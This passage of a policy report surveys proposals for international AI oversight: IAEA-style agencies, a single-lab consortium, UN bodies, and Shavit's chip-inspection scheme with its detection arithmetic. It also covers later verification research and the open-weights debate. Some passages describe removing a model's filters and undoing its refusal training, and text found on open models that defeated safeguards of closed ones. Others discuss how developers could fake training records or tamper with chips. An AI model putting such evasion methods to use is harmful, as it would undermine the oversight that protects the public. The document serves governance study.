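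They did not explain why a state would join. They wanted companies to first adopt parts of the system voluntarily and individual countries to require them later. Some of this has happened. By late 2026 outside assessors were working inside American laboratories, and California had made safety frameworks compulsory. But neither step gives an international agency any authority over a laboratory in another country.

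The proposal is also in tension with OpenAI's argument that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The proposed agency would have to find every project above the threshold, including secret ones. It could do so without such surveillance only while dangerous projects remain large enough to notice. If a small group could one day build superintelligence cheaply, the agency would need much the same surveillance as a ban.

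### One laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that a single secure facility develop advanced AI for all member states. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can. The members would forbid everyone else to train a model above a set amount of compute. Cloud companies would block larger training runs, governments would verify one another's enforcement, and non-members could not buy specialised chips. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis thought that testing a finished model might come too late, because a system could become dangerous during training.

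The facility would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If that failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its staff would undergo strict background checks and work in separate groups. The proposal suggested a neutral location such as Singapore.

The proposed limit for everyone else was 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. The ban would have outlawed training runs as large as some that companies had already completed. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a run at the limit costs about $2 million, so governments would have had to police many more organisations than the few at the frontier. Developers could still have built smaller, specialised models.

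States would join for an equal share of the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. This is a good offer to a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, but a poor one to the United States, which would give up its lead. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left political feasibility aside, so they did not discuss what would persuade the leading state to join.

A similar plan failed in 1946. The United States' Baruch Plan would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China might suspect the same of a consortium built largely on American expertise.

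Security is another weakness. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which Hausenloy and colleagues cited as proof that a project with 130,000 workers can keep its secrets. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the spying that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak even under comparable security. A leak would be especially dangerous under a monopoly, because nobody outside the facility would have a system to match the stolen one.

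### The United Nations in 2023

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had supported an agency like the IAEA before the Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. At the debate, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the aviation organisation and the IPCC as inspirations. The three do very different work: the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation organisation audits governments, and the IPCC writes reports.

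Guterres also said AI would be difficult to govern because powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could move around the world "while leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field. The first two points count against the IAEA model he had just recommended.

The states at the UN Security Council meeting had different priorities. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, who chaired it, said that AI "knows no borders" and promoted the summit planned for the autumn. China wanted the UN to play the central coordinating role, and Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) quotes its warning that AI must not become a "runaway horse". The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Mozambique favoured negotiating a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. The United Arab Emirates wanted common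 rules before a crisis came, but feared that rigid ones would hold back emerging economies.

Russia questioned whether AI belonged before the UN Security Council and suggested several years of expert discussion instead, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). Its attitude matters for any agency modeled on the IAEA, which reports serious violations to the Council, because Russia, China and the United States can each veto a response there.

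Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems. He expected any approach to fail if it began with grand ideas and had no way to measure what AI systems could do. This was a fair warning about most of the designs of 2023, because inspectors who could enter a laboratory would still need to know what to test for.

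In October Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, which published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December. The report listed seven functions for global governance, from regular scientific assessments to holding states and companies to agreed norms. It did not specify which institutions should carry them out, but it did not rule out binding rules with global enforcement. In its final report in September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office within the UN, but did not recommend an agency.

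*Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal, found that international leaders most often proposed some version of a global agency, but it warned the UN against creating a very broad one without a specific mandate. An agency that had to deal with bias, jobs, weapons and the risk of extinction would have trouble deciding what to inspect first.

### Would nuclear inspection work for AI?

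Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, two specialists in international security, rejected the comparison with the IAEA in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), an article for the London think tank Chatham House. They credited the agency with extraordinary success, except in Iraq in the late 1980s and in North Korea, whose programme it failed to reverse. But they argued that this success depends on physical and political conditions that AI lacks. The table combines their points with others from the debate.

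| What helped nuclear inspection | How frontier AI compares |
|---|---|
| The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger | Experts disagree about how great the danger is |
| A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Training at the frontier needs thousands of advanced chips, but running a copied model needs few |
| These materials leave traces that inspectors can measure | Files leave almost none, though large data centres are hard to hide |
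| Inspectors work with fixed quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium | The amount of compute that matters changes as algorithms improve |
| Governments ran the early programmes | Private companies lead |
| The strongest powers wanted to keep the bomb from others, and inspectors left their arsenals alone | The strongest powers have most of the projects that need inspecting |
| States that accepted inspection could get help with nuclear energy | The same model can be both useful and dangerous |

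Afina and Lewis argued that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain because it is mostly software. They are right about finished models, which people can copy and run almost anywhere. Their argument is weaker for frontier training, which they acknowledged can require supercomputers. Ho and colleagues noted that heavy use of computing power might make large projects easier to track. A limited agency would not need to track every program that uses AI, though how well inspectors could check chips is a separate technical question.

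Setting a threshold is a lasting problem because a significant amount of compute "will always be a moving target", as PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, points out. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, a training run that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026. An agency could lower its threshold to match, but each reduction might require new negotiations.

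Nuclear inspection was also less effective at first than the comparison suggests. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. According to Trager and colleagues, it then began to use information from national intelligence services. In the 1990s it also began sampling dust and surfaces, a method that now reveals tiny traces of nuclear material. An AI agency might likewise start badly and improve, but it would not have decades to do so if the people who expect superhuman AI within a few years are right.

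The difference in the great powers' interests is the hardest to overcome. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any, and only they must accept inspections. Hatz reports the view that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss most frontier AI development.

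The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other small groups, as Trager and colleagues noted. But small groups are likely to use copied models, which inspectors can hardly detect. Inspectors could find large training runs, though these are the projects that the two governments least want each other to see.

Defenders of the nuclear comparison use it more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds useful lessons in how nuclear regulators balanced control with peaceful uses. Hatz argues that nuclear history can be valuable for its differences from AI as well as its similarities, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but it doesn't show that an inspectorate would work. AI Frontiers'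 *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models.

Afina and Lewis preferred an international body inspired by the IPCC, along with national approval of AI products similar to the approval of new drugs. Governments have so far followed their advice on the international body more closely than any of the plans for inspection.

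### What exists in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to the commission that Ho and colleagues described. Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a review of the science, led by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations.

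Government representatives approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's writers have the final say over its content, so the report is faster to produce and harder for a government to weaken. They also published shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow for the subject. But no government has formally accepted the findings, so any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

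In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups exchange views once a year. The first meeting is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has the power to inspect AI developers or bind states.

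National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run joint tests to find out why institutes get different results from the same model, the kind of measurement Clark said was missing. In December 2025 the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It does a little of the work of the proposed standards organisation and safety project, but it has no authority over developers. Each institute can examine a model only if national law or the company allows it. China, one of the two countries that matter most, was not a founding member.

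In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries and better align rules and technical standards. The proposal is closest to the Collaborative of Ho and colleagues, and it included no power to inspect laboratories or punish violations. It may appeal to countries that feel left out of a network of mostly rich states, since it offers them access to technology and requires them to give up very little.

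Nobody has built the inspectorate OpenAI proposed, the certifying organisation Trager and colleagues proposed, or MAGIC. The European Union comes closest to having an international regulator with real powers, because the European Commission can demand information from developers, fine them and restrict their models across 27 countries. The Commission has this authority because EU members had already spent decades building common courts and a common market, but it has little power over developers that do not want European customers.

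## Could anyone check compliance? Counting chips and training runs

International inspectors would need a way to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones. Both use the same kinds of chips and buildings, and they may differ only in their code, data or duration. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard University, proposed a way to check compliance in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. His design was meant to let governments check one another's large training runs without seeing anyone's data or models, and without monitoring personal computers. He also listed the problems that researchers would have to solve before anyone could build it.

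### From the chip factory to the inspector

The design relies on the fact that training leaves a distinctive result. A model's weights at any moment depend on the data it has processed, the order of that data, the developer's settings and the random numbers it started from. Two different runs will practically never produce the same weights, so a copy of even some of the weights can identify the run behind them. An inspection would work like this:

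1. Governments monitor the factories able to make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Every chip gets a permanent serial number, and a shared directory records who owns it, including after a resale.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps this snapshot. The chip stores a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot that in practice no other set of weights would match.
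3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the settings, the data in order and full copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of the record, which commit the developer to one version without revealing what is in it.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory and examine them in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
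5. For every hash they find, the developer has to produce a training record that accounts for it. On computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, they rerun short stretches of the recorded training and see whether they get nearly the same weights.
6. If the record holds up, a program on those computers checks it against the agreed rules, for instance on total compute, types of data or scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

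A developer that refused to cooperate would look guilty, much like a company that will not show an auditor its accounts.

Checking the training record is the least developed part of the design. Rerunning a whole training run would cost as much as the original, and tiny hardware errors make even a faithful rerun diverge from it. Researchers had devised ways to check a few segments of a run, mainly to settle who owned a model, but others had already fooled some of these methods. Shavit hoped for better methods and pointed out that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

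Advanced chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners had agreed to have them monitored.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large run uses many chips and any one of them can expose it. Shavit's formula gives the number they must sample in each monitoring period:

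s ≥ [ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) ] × (T_m ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's worked case |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | About 19,000 |
| p | Chance of detecting the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the run, in operations | About 10^25 |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
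| C | Chips in the pool | 10 million |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

H ÷ aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days. Dividing that by C gives the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−f·T_m) is the probability that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms then give the number of inspections needed to reduce the risk of missing the run every time to 1 − p. If the run lasts through several monitoring periods, inspectors can look for it in each one, so T_m ÷ T lowers the number of inspections needed per period.

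In the worked example, inspectors look for a training run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Ten million is more than five times the world's stock of such chips in 2022. The run needs at least 1,270 chips for 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has about a one in 7,900 chance of having been used in it. If the chip was used, an inspection has a 95% chance of finding a snapshot. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors have to check about 232,000 chips a year.

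Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, so the job would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The rate is plausible if owners bring their chips to a central site, but nobody had measured it. The estimate also leaves out the people and computers needed to check the training records.

Training runs that use a larger share of the pool's computing power take fewer inspections to catch. For a pool of ten million ordinary H100 chips, Shavit calculated that catching a run the size of GPT-3, the 2020 model, would take 2.43 million inspections a year, while catching one of 1.3 × 10^28 operations would take only 58.

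His guarantee also applies only to runs that reach at least twice H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove that a run exceeded H, because the developer could have stopped there. To catch runs that reach the legal limit, inspectors would have to set H at half that limit, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

### What better algorithms do to the count

As algorithms improve, governments that want to prevent AI from gaining a particular ability have to keep lowering their limit on training compute. Inspectors then have to find smaller training runs.

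The table below applies Shavit's formula to his worked case after two years of such progress. The calculation is not Shavit's, and it changes only the size of the run.

| Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Size of run after two years | Chips needed for 30 days | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 × 10^24 | 1,270 | 232,000 | 232 |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 320 | 930,000 | 930 |
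| Sixfold | 2.75 × 10^23 | 35 | 8.3 million | 8,300 |

The UK government relied on the twofold rate in 2023. At the sixfold rate, the compute falls 36-fold in two years, and inspectors have to make roughly 8 million checks a year, nearly one for every chip in the pool. By then, Shavit's small inspectorate would be about 30 times the size of the IAEA's.

That figure may be too high, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which the transformer was introduced in 2017 gives about 91 times. Someone with a few dozen chips can therefore gain less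 than a rate of progress estimated from the largest training runs would suggest.

But progress also seems to have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs can also reduce this error, so the figures do not measure efficiency alone. According to IT之家, however, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, and thinks progress may accelerate as AI takes over more of the research.

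Shavit expected better algorithms and faster chips to make it harder to police models at any fixed level of ability. But he argued that society most needs time to adapt to the newest models, and that the training runs for those models would still be large enough to detect.

### Do the largest runs still matter most?

Shavit acknowledged that his scheme would be useful only as long as the most dangerous models needed large training runs, and that specialists disagreed about how long that would last. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

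Yet Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because computers outside the monitoring system might soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones might have used more. Nesov thought the outcome depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

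Inspectors could still detect frontier training despite the disclosure. In Shavit's pool of ten million fast chips, finding a run of 10^26 operations would take only about 23,000 inspections a year, a tenth of the number in his worked example. The more serious problem is that a legal limit of 10^26 operations would allow most of the year's Claude models, while a much lower limit would require far more inspections.

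The pool of computing power is growing too. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Whenever the world's computing power doubles, inspectors have to make twice as many checks to find a run of the same size.

To make training records harder to fake, Shavit suggested that developers commit to their training data before they start. He saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error and produces much of its data along the way. This gap was minor in 2023, but it matters much more now that models owe so much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

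Developers also use a lot of compute outside training, for experiments and for running finished models. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $190 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A limit on single runs does not restrict the rest, some of which powers AI systems that help design their successors.

### Can inspectors trace and trust the chips?

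Shavit thought advanced chips would be traceable because few factories can make them and most buyers are data-centre operators, who can keep track of what they own. But he noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features he wanted, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Far more are in use now, and no international directory of them exists.

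Smuggling suggests how incomplete a directory would be at first. American prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China, and nobody knows how many chips have got through. Export controls depend mainly on licences and don't follow every chip from the factory, as Shavit's tracing would, so the smuggling doesn't prove that tracing would fail. But a country that joined an agreement today would have to declare its smuggled chips, and other members would have no independent count to check the declaration against. Fairly small errors would matter, because by Shavit's figures about 4,000 H100s working at full efficiency for a year could complete a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations.

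A directory also needs a definition of the chips it covers. Shavit left out gaming chips, which exchange data far more slowly than an H100 and so are poorly suited to large-scale training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international agreements, also leaves out gaming chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining an AI chip among the main issues for any monitoring system.

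Shavit thought a government with unlimited physical access to the chips could probably get past their security, but he expected the attack to leave physical damage that inspectors could see, especially if manufacturers used packaging that shows when someone has opened it. Inspectors would also have to trust the company that designed the chip, which would be hard for China because most advanced designs are American. Shavit recommended open-source security components, which each side could examine for itself.

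*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that verification that withstands highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build. That is a reason to develop and test verification tools early, and to combine them with simple physical checks.

The scheme does not cover stolen model weights. Shavit thought that policing people's own computers to stop them from running copied models would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A country could keep to every limit on training and still obtain a dangerous model by stealing it. An agreement on training would therefore need good security at every laboratory allowed to train models, which chip inspections do not provide.

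### What researchers have built since

By 2026 verification had become a small research field. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on it that May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They discussed techniques including cryptographic proofs, recomputation and sensors. Researchers from China and the West have also worked on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

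One promising technique is to measure the electric current supplied to a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of this current while a graphics chip was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and running a model, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson had tried to disguise the training. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

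The method does not depend on the chip's own security, a considerable advantage over Shavit's snapshots. But it needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. If part of the recording is missing, the detector raises constant alarms, and if it is corrupt, the detector can fail without warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at a rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 a day. Inspectors would need a way to combine the signals before they could accuse anyone.

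Cryptography has also advanced since 2023, when Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for cutting-edge training. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced a response. The provider commits to a particular model and can then prove that each answer came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify that companies are following rules on pacing. These proofs apply to running a model, though, and cannot show what the company's other chips were doing at the time.

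Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against researching only how to confirm that chips are running permitted models. Such checks can support a treaty that halts all training. A treaty that allows some training would also require inspectors to check that training runs stay within agreed limits, which is probably harder. But states may be more willing to accept a limit than a halt, so neglecting this research now could narrow the agreements available later.

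Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose accounting for all of a company's compute, including the compute that a limit on single training runs would miss. Each company would log every task and the chip-hours it used, and auditors would check the log. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

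Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company limited to 20% might be using 26%, still far less than 66%. It may be harder to agree on which research counts as making models more capable. Anthropic voluntarily published a snapshot of its compute allocation in September 2026, but auditors would still need to check a company's own figures.

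These tools are not ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, countries could already verify a halt, but few would accept those conditions. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

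Nuclear history suggests that states will also argue about how much inspection to allow. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963 differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The Soviet Union would accept three, and the United States wanted at least seven. They did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. Shavit's 232,000 inspections seem unachievable by comparison, but a government could send chips to a neutral site for inspection instead of letting foreigners into its data centres.

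In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes that verification should not be designed only for the worst case, and that technical work should begin even when an agreement looks unlikely. A 10% chance of missing a violation sounds alarming if a single secret training run could end the world. For a less extreme danger, a 90% chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a government, depending on the consequences.

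### After inspectors find a violation

Suppose a forbidden model is worth G to the country that trains it, and inspectors catch 90% of forbidden training runs. If a country that is caught loses the model, cheating leaves it worse off on average if the penalty is greater than one-ninth of G. If it keeps the model, the penalty has to be ten times as large, or about 1.11 times G.

Under Shavit's scheme, the country would often keep the model, because inspectors might find the training run as late as 30 days after it ended. They could look for smaller runs to catch a large one before it finished, but this would require more inspections. Kimpson's sensors respond within seconds, so they would be much more useful here if they worked at scale.

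*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a country to switch off its chips if the treaty's inspection body could not get enough assurance about how they were being used, even without proof of a violation. Inspectors would have to keep confirming that the chips stayed off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. It also gives the inspection body great power, because a data centre might have to close only because the inspectors' tools are poor. People could still use existing AI services on chips that inspectors could verify.

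A government that decided to cheat might refuse to switch off its chips. Shavit stressed that his scheme requires the continuous consent of the country under inspection, so a country can withdraw and end the inspections at any time. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether enforcement is technically feasible. It sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would determine the outcome of most real cases.

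The trade and chip sanctions that Trager and colleagues proposed could hurt a small country, but they would do little to the United States, and existing chip controls leave less to withhold from China. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules could cause a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent.

If the United States or China cheated, the most credible penalty would be that the other resumed its own training. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The threat works if each country prefers mutual restraint to a race, and if inspectors detect cheating before it brings a decisive lead. With the best Chinese model about three months behind the best public American one, a warning within 30 days would probably leave time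 to respond, though a month could be too long if AI systems were improving themselves quickly.

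## When models are released: open weights and defence against misuse

Counting chips does not stop anyone from copying a finished model once its developer has published the weights. Whether developers should publish weights was a sensitive subject in 2023. According to the UK government's summaries of the Bletchley discussions, participants in the roundtable on the role of scientists wanted people to discuss open and closed release, "but not too heatedly".

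### Why a release is final

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, ban users and fix a weakness for everyone at once. It permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

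Releasing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards of other models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models to find text that defeated those models' safeguards. The same text worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

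A developer also cannot count on repairing a model after its release. People usually want security updates for their computers because the updates protect them, but a safety update for an AI model often removes an ability, and the people who most want that ability have the most reason to keep the old version.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it had approved. A week later somebody leaked them, and they have been online ever since. The leak showed that a company can lose control of a model through a single careless or dishonest recipient, which is a reason for tighter security, but it also suggested that restrictions would fail anyway. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because the weights of a large model usually fit into less than 256 gigabytes.

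In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. The licence prohibited commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and the use of the model's answers to train other large language models. Because of these conditions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, called Meta's use of the term "open source" misleading. The conditions matter to businesses but would do little to stop someone already planning a serious crime.

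SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls the largest version of Llama 2 the first open model that approached the frontier. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train it. Anyone could run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues did not think that the models of 2023 posed the most extreme risks, and they agreed that open-source software had done a great deal of good. When programmers publish their code, more people look for flaws, and publication usually helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would remain true for highly capable AI models.

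Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about when publishing a discovery helps attackers and when it helps defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how many extra people will work on a defence, whether a good fix exists, and how quickly the fix reaches everyone. Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help defenders, because attackers can often find a flaw themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Publishing an AI model may give attackers abilities they could not have developed alone, while researchers often do not know what causes a fault and can only partly correct it. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ between models and uses.

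They wrote that some models would be too risky to release "at least initially", but did not ask for a permanent ban, because those models might become safe to release once society had better defences. Until then, developers could release a model in stages, let outside researchers study it through a special service, or send the weights to a few vetted groups. Sending out the weights is the least reassuring of these options, because Meta had tried it with LLaMA and the weights leaked.

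The Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reached a similar view. Its participants saw benefits in open models, such as transparency and research, but said that it was "impossible to withdraw" a dangerous one after release. They asked for an open discussion of how to balance the benefits and risks. The summit as a whole got no further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate about open-source models in a single sentence that mentions a risk and a benefit.

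### The case for openness

Around the time of the summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Ng and Narayanan signed it, along with the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but pointed out that people abuse closed ones too. In their experience, public access and scrutiny made technology safer, and hasty regulation could concentrate power.

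The signatories acknowledged differing views on how to manage the release of open models, and the statement does not say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish, so it is compatible with much of what Seger and colleagues wrote. The main difference between the two texts is that Mozilla treats software as the normal case, and decades of experience with software support the claim about scrutiny. But a flawed browser can be updated, and much of the worry about AI models is that a released model may not get an update.

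Jeremy Howard, the AI developer who had co-written a reply to the Statement on AI Risk, made a more radical argument. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay published eight days before the release of Llama 2, attacked the licensing plan of Anderljung and colleagues. The argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never serve a harmful purpose.
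2. A rule that requires such a guarantee therefore means that the public may use the model only through a narrow, supervised service.
3. People inside the companies keep the full model, which is far more powerful than the service.
4. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants money or power will try to get the full model. They may build one, steal one, or rise to a senior position at a company or agency that controls one.
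5. The full model ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, and everybody else is defenceless against them.

Howard thought licensing would be dangerous if AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing feared, because the more powerful the technology, the worse it would be to leave it in a few hands. He was not worried about the case where AI turned out to be merely useful, since licensing would then be an annoyance and might protect incumbents.

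### Would containment concentrate power?

Many people who did not share Howard's enthusiasm for open models shared his fear of concentrated power. Lazar and colleagues thought the history of technology showed that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) warned that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, one security flaw might affect everyone, and those companies would decide what speech was acceptable. They added that if people talked to chatbots all day, the chatbots' "opinions" could shift public opinion on a massive scale. Even the scientists' roundtable at Bletchley mentioned the concentration of power on the internet as something to beware of.

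Events since 2023 support the third step of Howard's argument. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they use them to build the next ones. But no licensing law caused this. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights private for both commercial and safety reasons, and would probably have done so without any regulation. Competition has limited their power, and it increasingly comes from Chinese companies that publish their weights. A ban on open weights would remove that check, and customers who dislike one company's prices or rules would have fewer alternatives.

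Seger and colleagues replied that open weights spread some kinds of power much better than others. Open weights let many people adapt a model, use it and profit from it, but they give the public very little say in how companies develop AI and do not supply the money and chips needed to train the next frontier model. The original developer may even gain influence, because it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products for free. People can also share the benefits of a system that only a few may operate. For example, a laboratory could run, under close supervision, a drug-discovery model that can also design poisons, and everyone could have the medicines.

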